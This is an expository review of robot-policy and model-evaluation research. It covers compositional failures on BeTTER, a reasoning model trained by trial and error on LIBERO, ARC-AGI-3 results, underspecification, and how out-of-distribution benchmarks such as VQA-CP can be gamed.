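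BeTTER has ten basic tasks, such as packing a fruit lunch or stacking plates, and 60 variations on them. For each basic task, people recorded a few demonstrations by remote control, and software adapted these to other positions and objects. The researchers trained three policies on the resulting demonstrations: π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6, and Being-H0.5. All three score about 97% or more on LIBERO.

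*RoboFollow* (September 2026) scores a policy's intent (what it chooses to do) separately from its execution (how skillfully it does it). In one scene, the intent score of a policy called ACoT-VLA fell from 96.4% at the easiest level to 34.0% at the hardest, so poor motor control was not the only problem.

### Fries and a drink without the burger

In BeTTER's fast-food task, the training demonstrations show the robot packing a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. The testers ask for fries and then a drink.

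| Policy | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% |

The policies were far from perfect on the familiar sequences, so some failures on the new one are to be expected. We can estimate how many. Let $b$, $f$ and $d$ be the reliability of packing the burger, the fries and the drink. If errors are independent, π0.5's scores on the familiar sequences give $bf = 0.60$ and $bd = 0.45$. Since $b$ is at most 1,

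$$fd = \frac{0.60 \times 0.45}{b^2} \ge 0.27.$$

π0.5 should therefore have packed fries and then a drink at least 27% of the time. The same calculation gives 30% for GR00T-N1.6 and 26% for Being-H0.5. All three did much worse, and compounding error would explain the scores of 5% and 15% only if failures on the two steps never coincided.

The paper does not give the number of attempts, but all the percentages are multiples of 5, which would fit 20 attempts per sequence. If so, π0.5 succeeded once and Being-H0.5 never, where we would expect at least five successes. That is unlikely to be chance. GR00T-N1.6 succeeded three times instead of the expected six or more, which could be chance.

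According to the paper, the policies reached for the burger first regardless of the instruction, because every demonstration they learned from began that way. The paper calls this behavioural inertia.

This test does not entirely rule out unfamiliar movement as a cause of failure. In training, the arm always reached for the fries after packing a burger, but here it must reach for them from its resting position, with all the burgers still on the table. The LIBERO-Plus results showed that many policies perform poorly from an unfamiliar starting pose. That could explain a clumsy reach for the fries, but is unlikely to explain a reach for the burger. The paper doesn't report how many failed attempts began with the burger, which would settle the question.

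### A table that starts with one burger

The same task also tests whether a policy tracks its progress. In training, the table started with two burgers and the robot packed one first, so a table with one burger always meant that the burger step was done and the next item was due. When the testers removed one burger before the start and left the instruction unchanged, the policies skipped the remaining burger and went straight for the fries.

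One rule would produce both this mistake and the previous one, even though they look like opposites. The robot would reach for a burger if there are two, and for the next item if there is one. This rule fits every demonstration but doesn't depend on what the robot has already packed. The paper reports no success rates for this test, so we don't know how consistently the three policies made the mistake.

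A policy that chooses its movements from the current camera images has no record of its earlier steps. It has to infer its progress from the scene, as AtomTree's planner did before it received such a record. A lack of memory may therefore be part of the problem, although a policy could have checked whether the packed food included a burger.

### When "red" means "down"

A third test, in which the robot prepares coffee, measures how well each policy follows instructions when they are paired with a different layout than in training. The scene contains a red object and a blue one, with one at the top and the other at the bottom. When the training instructions named a colour, the red object was at the bottom, so the testers moved it to the top. They also gave instructions that named a position, using a layout that had not been paired with such instructions in training. The table shows how often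 each policy grasped the right object, where guessing gives 50%.

| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6 scored 100% on positions but was almost always wrong about colours. It had apparently learned that "red" means "move down" and "blue" means "move up", since a policy that ignored the instruction would average about 50% over the two colours. The perfect score on positions does not show better understanding, because "top" means "move up" whichever object is there, so linking words to movements is enough to get the right result.

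Being-H0.5 instead favoured the upper object, while π0.5 often stopped moving early. The researchers suspect that the word and the image pulled π0.5's planned movement in opposite directions and cancelled out, but they did not test this.

π0.5 did better when the testers replaced a red apple with a red block. It correctly left the block alone in 85% of attempts, which it could not have done by relying on colour and position. On a cluttered desk with an unfamiliar layout, though, all three policies made many wrong grasps, such as picking up a computer mouse when they should have been clearing away rubbish.

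### A lemon, a mangosteen and a real robot

The researchers repeated some of these tests with a real SO101 robot arm. They trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations, 25 for each combination of two tasks and two layouts. One task was to put a lemon into a basket, and the other was to put in all the fruits, first a lemon and then a mangosteen.

The policy depended heavily on exact positions. If the researchers moved a fruit to a new place, the arm reached for a position from training. They therefore kept the fruits in places used in training for the remaining tests and varied only which ones were on the table, already in the basket or missing.

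In the lemon task, π0.5 packed the lemon when it was on the table and correctly stayed still when it was already in the basket. When there was no lemon, it grasped at another object or at nothing. The researchers don't count this as a clear failure, because the instruction makes no sense without a lemon.

The task with both fruits gave these results:

| | Mangosteen on table | Mangosteen in basket | Mangosteen missing |
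|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon on table | Packs both | Packs the lemon and stops | Packs the lemon, then grasps at nothing |
| Lemon in basket | Freezes | Stays still, correctly | Moves back and forth or grasps at nothing |
| Lemon missing | Packs the mangosteen | Stays still, correctly | Unclear what it should do |

In the middle row, the basket suggests the first step is done, but the arm is in its starting position. These two signs never occurred together in training. The researchers think this conflict made the policy freeze, much as in the coffee task.

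The policy did more than replay fixed movements, although they describe it as doing little else. It handled five of the eight clear cases correctly, including two that a fixed sequence would have failed. When the lemon was missing, it skipped the first step and packed the mangosteen, and when the mangosteen was already in the basket, it stopped after the lemon.

The evidence is also limited to one policy, one robot and one pair of fruits, and the paper reports an overall result for each arrangement without giving the number of attempts. These trials show that such failures can happen outside a simulator, but not how often.

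### Small models, small images and movement habits

The proposed explanation for the failures has three parts. Robots need quick responses, so developers build policies on small vision-language models and give them a single small image instead of several detailed ones. Training on demonstrations then rewards accurate movements, and a policy that already has a weak grasp of the scene learns habits of movement instead.

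To test the first two parts, they took InternVL-3.5, a general vision-language model, and made it more like the model inside a robot policy. They measured the effect with two question-answering benchmarks, RefSpatial, which tests locating objects and places in an image, and EgoPlan-Bench2, which tests planning.

| Version | RefSpatial | EgoPlan-Bench2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 27.5% | 40.8% |
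| 4 billion | 23.0% | 36.8% |
| 2 billion | 6.0% | 33.4% |
| 2 billion, with added robot and image-text training | 29.5% | 32.0% |
| The same, with one image of 224 × 224 pixels | 7.5% | 32.0% |

Smaller versions did worse on both benchmarks, which supports the first part of the explanation. But size alone doesn't determine the scores. The 7-billion-parameter version of RoboBrain-2.0, a model built for robots, scored only 33.2% on planning, about the same as the 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL.

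The small image had a more limited effect. It undid the gain in locating things but left the planning scores unchanged to two decimal places in all four categories of EgoPlan-Bench2. Either the smaller image did not affect how the model processed these questions, or there was a reporting error. In both cases, the comparison offers no evidence that low resolution harms planning, the ability most relevant to the fast-food tests. Low resolution is a more plausible explanation for the failures on the cluttered desk.

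None of these comparisons tested whether a larger model or sharper images would help a policy with a BeTTER robot task, such as the request for fries and a drink, so the link between the benchmark losses and the robot failures remains a conjecture.

The evidence for the third part is a comparison of three policy versions that tied on LIBERO but differed on CALVIN, which doesn't isolate the cause. GR00T-N1.6 provides another clue. Its vision-language model was frozen during training for BeTTER, and only the parts that turn the model's output into movements were updated. Training on the BeTTER tasks therefore can't have damaged what the vision-language model had already learned, but GR00T-N1.6 still learned to treat "red" as a direction. In GR00T-N1.6, that association must have formed in the parts that produce movement.

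### Would more varied demonstrations remove the habit?

If every demonstration in the fast-food test starts with a burger, the instruction provides zero bits of information at the first step, by the measure Xu and colleagues applied to LIBERO. The failure may then reflect these demonstrations rather than a general inability to recombine steps. The other tests have the same weakness, because red was always at the bottom when an instruction named a colour, and the table always started with two burgers.

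The result is still meaningful despite this objection. A new employee who had only seen orders packed burger first would still pack the fries first if told to, because they already know what "first" and "fries" mean. All three policies had extensive earlier training on images, language and robot movements, but it did not give them an ability to do this that lasted through training on a narrow set of demonstrations.

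More varied data would show whether they can acquire it. Suppose there are four foods, which allow 12 ordered pairs. The robot could train on eight pairs, chosen so that every food comes first in two and second in two others, and be tested on the remaining four. Every pair would start from the same full table, so the robot could identify the first step only from the instruction, which would provide 2 bits of information about that step instead of none. The arm would also have practised reaching every food from the arm's resting position, which would close the gap in the kinematic isolation. For the progress test, the number of burgers at the start could vary between demonstrations.

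If a policy then succeeded on the four new orders, the burger habit would seem to come from the data. If it reliably packed all eight familiar orders but still failed on the new ones, that would be much better evidence that it can't recombine the steps it knows. Training versions with small and large vision-language models on the same demonstrations would also test the researchers' explanation directly.

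There is some reason to expect improvement, because π0.5 usually picked the right object after Xu and colleagues trained it on scenes with randomly chosen targets. But that task had only one step, and choosing the right object is easier than doing two steps in a new order and keeping track of which is done.

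## Reasoning models as robot controllers, with lower scores and smaller drops

The policies that reached for the burger first had learned by imitating demonstrations. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead started with a general model that already followed written instructions well, and trained it on LIBERO by trial and error, without demonstrations. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, has open weights and 27 billion parameters, and it reasons in text before it answers. After training, it scored much lower than π0.5 on the ordinary test but much higher when the task changed.

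### One round of control

The model moves the arm in rounds, each with four steps:

1. It receives images from a fixed camera and from one on the gripper, with a list of numbers for the gripper's position and orientation.
2. It reasons in text about the scene and the task, for about 3,200 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of one).
3. It writes a change for each number, such as 5 centimetres down.
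4. Ordinary robot software works out the joint angles and moves the arm until it arrives or something blocks it.

The next round starts with new images. The model's input still includes the instruction and all earlier rounds, so it has a record of what it has already done. The model has no separate software for finding objects or planning a grasp.

Before training, the model succeeded in 1.6% of LIBERO attempts. Tang and colleagues then had it make groups of eight attempts from the same starting position. An attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the simulator registers success and 0 if not, and its weight in training is

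$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, including the reasoning, and everything in the failed ones less likely.

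If all eight attempts fail, there is nothing to compare, so the group is useless. With a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in eight is $1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$. On the Long suite, where the model started at 0.4%, the chance is about 3%. Tang and colleagues therefore trained on the other three suites first and added Long later.

This reward depends only on the result, whereas imitation also penalises a policy for reaching the bowl by a different route from the demonstration.

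### Where the ranking reverses

| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, object positions swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, different task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus, all changes | 85.7% | 62.2% |

A model that starts at 74.4% has fewer points to lose, so it is fairer to compare how much of its original success rate each system keeps. When positions are swapped, the reasoning model keeps 77% and π0.5 keeps 21%. When the task changes, they keep 77% and 1%. But on LIBERO-Plus, where the right action mostly stays the same, π0.5 keeps 88% and the reasoning model 84%. The reasoning model is therefore more robust only when the robot has to do something different.

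π0.5 seems to have learned very reliable movements that belong to particular scenes. New wording or a new colour leaves those movements correct, so it hardly loses anything. When the instruction names another task, it tends to carry out the one it trained on in that scene. The reasoning model seems to have learned a less reliable but more general procedure, in which it finds the object that the instruction names and works the gripper towards it. This fails about a quarter of the time even in familiar conditions, but it still works fairly often when the bowl has moved.

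The reasoning model could have taken the same shortcut of ignoring the instruction, because it trained on the same LIBERO tasks, most of which a policy can do without it. Yet even APT, the policy from Xu and colleagues, scored only about half as high as the reasoning model on the two changes that call for different behaviour, so narrow training tasks don't make the shortcut inevitable. A likely reason for the difference is that the reasoning model already used instructions before it controlled an arm, and training did not disturb this. Its scores on nine general benchmarks, including one for following instructions, did not measurably change.

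The 14-point loss on restyled objects is nearly as large as the 17-point loss on a different task, and it is harder to explain, because a bowl in another colour needs the same grasp. Perhaps the model relies on the literal description and performs worse when an instruction names a black bowl and the bowl is no longer black, but this is a guess. An unusual starting pose of the arm lowered its score even more, by 36.5 points. So the model also fails some invariance tests, and π0.5 handles the restyled objects far better.

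### Frontier models with the same controls

Tang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same images, numbers and output format, with no robot training. "Effort" in the table is a setting for how long a model reasons.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 26.0% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 44.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 82.6% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 77.4% | 80.6% |
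| Trained 27B model | 85.8% | 97.0% | 61.4% | 53.2% | 74.4% |
| π0.5 | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

Unless OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on LIBERO, which has been public since 2023, the model had no practised movements to repeat and every LIBERO task was new to it. That would make its 80.6% more impressive than a fine-tuned policy's 80%. However, Tang and colleagues did not test the model on LIBERO-PRO.

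The trained model beats GPT-6 Astra on Spatial and Object, where the scene mostly reveals the task, but falls well behind on Goal, where only the instruction specifies it. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned a partial shortcut. But 19% of its Goal attempts and 33% of its Long attempts ended because the record of the attempt filled its context. If it had completed all of those, it would have matched or beaten GPT-6 Astra on both suites, so the problem may instead be that it works too slowly.

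Other tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that it is better at choosing what to do than at doing it. In a pilot for *VICTR* (2026), it controlled a two-armed robot and always identified the relevant objects and their roles, but it executed the physical actions less well than robot-specific policies. *VICTR* reports no success rates for the pilot. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an early evaluation on the RoboDojo benchmark, where the model understood meaning well but was limited in precise control.

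If so, it makes sense to divide the work. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team from the company Galbot had GPT-6 Astra correct the target and bring the arm into position, then let π0.5 take over. This hybrid succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of RoboDojo. It used 625 million tokens over 50 attempts, compared with 1.13 billion when GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm directly.

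These scores depend on the interface as well as the model. *JustRUA* (2026) cites a study of Claude models in which performance depended strongly on how researchers connected the model to the robot.

### New tasks, new simulators and a real arm

Tang and colleagues tested how far the skills transfer, first after training on LIBERO and then after more training on two RoboDojo tasks. In these tasks, a simulated two-armed robot either picks up an object or uses a set square to push three blocks into a row.

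| Test | Before training | After LIBERO | After LIBERO and two RoboDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, pick up an object | 10.7% | 39.9% | 71.2% (trained) |
| RoboDojo, align blocks | 13.0% | 17.0% | 78.8% (trained) |
| RoboLab, 120 tabletop tasks | 5.4% | 22.1% | 37.3% |
| Real two-armed robot | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

They also tested the model on LIBERO's Long suite before it had trained on any Long task. It succeeded in 39.0% of attempts, up from 0.4%, while averaging about 72% on the three suites it had trained on. If it completed each part of a longer job as reliably as one of those tasks, and errors were independent, it would complete 52% of two-part jobs and 38% of three-part jobs. Its score on Long is therefore roughly what compounding errors would produce, and it shows no sign that longer tasks cause additional problems.

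Transfer to the new simulators was uneven. LIBERO training clearly helped with picking up objects, but the 4-point gain on aligning blocks is within the sampling error. On RoboLab, the final model scored 37.3%, beating a version of π0.5 trained on real-robot recordings, which scored 28.0%. It roughly equalled the best of the four policies in the comparison, Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which scored 36.8%. On the 17 most complex RoboLab tasks, however, Nvidia's policy scored 25.3% and the final model 13.2%.

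The final model did much worse on the full RoboDojo benchmark, succeeding in 21 of 540 attempts. Fifteen of those successes were on the two tasks it had trained on, which leaves six in 520 attempts, or about 1%, on the other tasks. Many of these tasks are long, and 370 of the 540 attempts ended because the model ran out of context. The model mainly transferred its ability to handle objects in fairly short tasks.

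The real robot was new to the model, and its training included no real-robot data. The final model picked up the object in 12 of 20 trials and aligned the blocks in 6 of 10. With 30 trials in all, the 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Its 12 failures were:

- six in which it ran out of its 25 rounds;
- three in which it left the blocks out of line;
- two in which it knocked over an air pump;
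- one in which a tennis ball rolled away.

It never picked up the wrong object, which again suggests that its weakness is execution. Both jobs repeat the two RoboDojo tasks from its training, so these trials show that the model can transfer a skill to a new robot and new objects, not that it can work out new actions. Tang and colleagues also had it copy *The Starry Night* as a simple line drawing and choose phenolphthalein to test whether a solution was alkaline. Neither task resembled anything in its training, but it succeeded only with detailed prompts, and there are no success rates for these tasks.

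### Four seconds to think before each move

The model's reasoning takes about 4.3 seconds per round on one of Nvidia's fastest chips, where it generates 747 tokens per second. The successful trials on the real robot took between 7 and 24 rounds, so at that speed the longest would include about 100 seconds of reasoning. This estimate is optimistic, because Tang and colleagues measured the speed on a compressed version of the model, which is less accurate and reasons for longer, while all the success rates come from the uncompressed version.

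GPT-6 Astra was even slower in Galbot's tests. Thirty seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model at an average of 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three quarter hours. The team paused the simulated physics during each call, which is impossible with a real robot. With a four-second delay before each movement, a robot could still cut a potato but could not react in time to catch one rolling off the board.

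### Does the reasoning explain the difference?

Tang and colleagues think reasoning is particularly important for handling new tasks. Their most direct evidence comes from running the same trained model at low reasoning effort. It reasoned for about 860 tokens per round instead of 3,230, and its success rate on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%.

This shows that the model depends on long reasoning to control the arm, though some of the drop may come from the low-effort setting, which it never used in training. It does not show that reasoning makes the model robust, because the test used the original LIBERO tasks, on which π0.5 scores 96.9% without any written reasoning. A low-effort run on LIBERO-PRO would be more informative. If the model still kept 77% of its success when the task changed, something other than long reasoning would be protecting it from the shortcut.

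Reasoning was also not sufficient. The untrained model reasoned at the same high effort and scored 1.6%, although it answered 68.5% of the questions correctly on ERQA, a benchmark of reasoning about physical situations. After training, its ERQA score was 66.5%, a change within the margin of error. So the model could answer most questions about the physical world when it had almost no ability to act in it, and learning to act did not improve its answers. Surely part of the reason is that the untrained model lacked motor skill, which ERQA doesn't test. Still, this separation between tasks is much like the one Sampat and colleagues described in 2022.

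The comparison with π0.5 can't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because the two systems differ in many other ways. π0.5 has roughly 3 billion parameters instead of 27 billion. It learned LIBERO from demonstrations instead of trial and error, had different pre-training, and doesn't use a record of all its earlier moves. Any of these differences could affect how it handles a new task. For example, trial and error puts the arm in many positions that no demonstration contains, which might help when objects move.

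Tang and colleagues did not test π0.5 themselves, either. Its LIBERO score comes from its developer's code repository, its LIBERO-PRO scores from Zhou and colleagues, and its LIBERO-Plus score from a third group. Different software or numbers of attempts could shift these figures by a few points, but could hardly explain the gap between 0.75% and 57.4%. The reversal is therefore well supported, though its cause is still unknown.

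A cleaner experiment would train the same 27-billion-parameter model on LIBERO in three ways: by imitation, by trial and error without written reasoning, and by trial and error with it. If the version without reasoning also handled new tasks, trial and error would explain that ability. But that version may be hard to train, because a model learns little from trial and error if it almost never succeeds. Tang and colleagues left out imitation because they lacked good demonstrations and worried that imitation would harm the model's general abilities.

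### Games in which the agent has to discover what its actions do

In LIBERO, the model can draw on general knowledge of what opening a drawer means. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, removes this help. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no rules, goal or list of objects. It has to work out what counts as winning by trying actions and observing what changes. The score compares its number of actions with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100% means that it completed every level at least as efficiently as they did.

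When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize's *Results* also lists the 100% score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it grows long. For GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, this mattered more than the amount of reasoning:

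| Effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from how well it retains what it has discovered. The household planner AtomTree likewise gained most from a record of completed steps. The adapted setup contains no hints about particular games, unlike some earlier software built around models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-made software of this kind and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

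These results are strong evidence that a model can learn what actions do from experience, because it can't guess the effect of an unlabelled action from what usually happens. A blind model can guess that way when a question mentions a cook and a wok. At maximum effort in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

But the games leave out much of what makes a robot's work difficult. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* notes that the model receives each frame as text, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image. ARC Prize points out that the goals are closed-ended and the rules deterministic. The same action in the same state therefore always has the same result, whereas a robot's gripper can slip on a bowl it has picked up many times before.

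## Why the gap persists, and what a failed stress test shows

On the original LIBERO tasks, π0.5 beats the reasoning model that Tang and colleagues trained by 22 points. When the instruction names a different task in a familiar scene, it trails by 57 points. A team that chose its policy by the score on the original tasks would pick π0.5 and see no sign of this weakness. Several common benchmark practices lead to this problem, even when nobody cheats.

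### A guarantee about more of the same

Ordinary tests draw their items from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues treat a score on such a test as a contract about the model's average performance on further data from that source. A factory that needs the same forty movements in the same scenes all day could rely on a 97% score on LIBERO, but the score doesn't guarantee similar performance if a bowl is moved.

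Same-source tests are also easy to make, because anyone can split a dataset at random. To make a shifted test, someone has to decide what to change, how much to change it, and what the right answer is after the change.

### Several rules, one score

A test drawn from the same source as the training data is more misleading because more than one kind of rule can pass it. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. The procedure returns one of these models arbitrarily.

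They distinguish underspecification, where a good rule and a bad rule score the same, from a conflict between the data and the goal. In one medical example of such a conflict, a network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The ink did predict cancer in that data, so a network that ignored it would have scored lower.

To tell the two apart, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 30 of BiT, a larger network with much more pre-training, changing only the random seed between copies of each. A conflict in the data should give every copy the same defect, while underspecification should make the copies differ. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, damaged versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings. "Spread" is the standard deviation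 between copies, in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50, average | Spread | BiT, average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The copies score almost the same on ordinary photographs, but on some damaged ones their scores vary at least ten times as much. A copy's score on ordinary photographs hardly predicts whether it will score above or below average on the damaged ones. Still, pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's score by 56 points, and changing the seed altered that drop by only a few points. Underspecification therefore explains the variation between copies, but not most of the drop, which all the copies share.

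BeTTER's coffee task looks like a case of underspecification in a robot, because three policies trained on the same demonstrations learned three different behaviors. But the policies also differ in design, so the random seed may have had little to do with it. In LIBERO scenes that nearly give away the instruction, a policy that uses the wording has only a tiny advantage in training.

### One name for several models

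Sampat and colleagues complained in 2022 that researchers were solving the various action tasks independently. The practice continues in robotics. For RoboSeed, Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 separately for LIBERO, RoboCasa and CALVIN, and they say so clearly. A reader who sees the three scores side by side could easily mistake three sets of weights for one policy.

Separate training makes sense because the same outputs can't control both RoboCasa's humanoid, which has hands and a waist, and LIBERO's arm, which has a gripper. But if each policy is trained to open drawers in only one simulator, training doesn't reward it for learning what drawers in the two simulators have in common.

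### What an average can hide

A model's average score can stay the same while many of its answers change. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and mild blur turns six right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right. Accuracy rises to 72%, although 14 answers depended on how sharp the picture was.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found this in real models when they tested 13 vision-language models under 19 kinds of image damage at five strengths. Mild damage sometimes raised accuracy, partly through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones. In other cases a model kept its answer but gave it much less probability, a drop that accuracy does not measure. The researchers chose items whose answers respond to damage, so answers to ordinary questions are probably more stable.

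In robotics, π0.5 nearly always completed some tasks with moved objects and never completed others, but its average hid this split. The answer format can hide as much as the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did far worse on CFG-Bench when it had to write its answers.

### When the stress test becomes the target

Stress tests are the obvious remedy, but they stop being good measures once they become targets, as Goodhart's law states. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) documents a clear case in VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures.

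The stress test was meant to catch models that answer from the wording of the question. Its designers grouped the questions in an existing dataset by their opening words and their answer, then assigned each whole group to either training or testing. For example, a type of question whose usual answer is "yes" in training tends to have "no" as its usual answer in the test. A model that has learned only the common answers should therefore do badly.

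But anyone who knows how the test was made can favour the answers that were rare in training. If 80% of the training answers to one type of question are "yes" and 20% are "no", weighting each answer by one over its frequency gives 1.25 for "yes" and 5 for "no". A program that guesses with these weights answers "no" 80% of the time. The paper includes a program that guesses this way from the question's opening words alone, without using the picture. Another method is to take an ordinary trained model and rule out its highest-scoring answer.

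| Method | Yes/no, shifted test | Number, shifted test | Yes/no, ordinary items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 79.5% |
| The same, favourite answer forbidden | 82.4% | 27.6% | 44.1% |
| Random guesses with inverted frequencies | 83.3% | 49.3% | 55.4% |
| Best earlier published score | 72.8% | 31.1% | not reported |

Random guessing beat every published method on both kinds of question, but it got almost nothing right on questions with other answers, such as objects or colours.

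VQA-CP had no validation set, so many earlier researchers tuned their models on the test set, mostly without intending to cheat. This rewards any method that happens to invert the answers. They then retrained on a more balanced dataset to measure ordinary performance, which hid how much accuracy their methods lost on ordinary items. One method in the paper raised the overall score on the shifted test from 38.8% to 55.4%. The same trained model lost 10 points on ordinary items from VQA-CP, but a retrained copy lost fewer than 3 on the balanced dataset. The paper therefore recommends testing the same trained model on shifted and ordinary items, and building benchmarks with several types and strengths of shift so that no single trick works on all of them.

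Fine-tuning on misleading examples carries a similar risk. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two open vision-language models on pictures with misleading cues. As the share of these pictures in the training data grew, the models did better on kinds of misleading cue they had not trained on, but worse on ordinary pictures. The paper suggests that shortcuts had been raising their scores on ordinary pictures. Alternatively, the models may have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is also a shortcut when most of the training pictures are misleading.

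Libra-VLA's extra training for LIBERO-Plus was legitimate, but its later score under moved cameras measures performance on a kind of change it has practised.

### The columns that score tables leave out

Readers could correct for much of this if papers reported more. The survey by Sampat and colleagues shows how little there often is to go on. Its score table covers 21 datasets:

- Eight have no human score, and for a ninth the human score uses a different measure from the model's.
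- One row, for ALFRED, is marked as coming from unseen surroundings.
- No row has a blind baseline.

Blind baselines, which are tested without the video, would have caught many flawed benchmarks. In the audit of 115 video benchmarks, attackers that had only the text of each item broke 30.

Differences in procedure can also make methods seem to improve when they haven't. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes an earlier project, DomainBed, that reran 14 training methods on seven image datasets under identical conditions. Most of the gains that papers had reported came from inconsistent procedures rather than better methods. The 2026 study likewise compares nine methods that combine several kinds of input under identical conditions. It also adds tests with one input missing, which earlier evaluations in that field had left out.

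Robot trials also suffer from small samples. APT succeeded with unfamiliar objects in 17 of 20 real attempts, and π0.5 succeeded in 11. If the two policies were equally reliable, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur about 8% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 60% and 80%, testers need about 80 attempts per policy. Running that many is tedious with a real arm because someone has to put the object back after each attempt.

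More attempts don't reduce the uncertainty from the random training seed, because they all use the same trained model. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* noted in 2020 that few researchers trained with several seeds, even when the differences between methods were small enough to be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues propose that each robot policy be released with a record of its seeds, the number of attempts per task, retries, time limits and the rules for excluding attempts. They applied this scheme to 12 trained models from four families but declined to rank them overall, because some measurements were missing and the procedures differed too much. More papers should probably do the same.

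### Do ordinary and shifted scores rise together?

There is a serious case that none of this matters much for choosing between models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted tests. Scores on the shifted tests were generally lower but closely tracked the ordinary scores. For 1,060 models that classified small photographs, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation when the shifted test was a newly collected set of images. It explained 98% for satellite images from later years and 97.5% for the poses of household objects under new lighting and textures. Changing a model's size or the amount of training data changed both scores but kept the model on the line. If this held everywhere, the best model on the ordinary test would also be the best one in a new kitchen.

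The lines are straight only after a conversion. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ turn an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Miller and colleagues prove a version of the relation for a simple case, in which a model separates two clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$, multiplies their width by $\gamma$, and also pushes them in a random direction. Then

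$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy gets about 82% after the shift, and one with 99% gets about 95%, so the better model stays ahead.

The proof holds only if the random push is independent of the model. In a space with many dimensions, such a push rarely aligns with the rule a particular model has learned. The relation can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the push. Testers who move the bowl because they suspect a memorised path are rather like that adversary, so the line is no reason to expect LIBERO scores to predict LIBERO-PRO scores.

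The relation also fails on some naturally occurring shifts. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, the shifted test images come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the shifted test.

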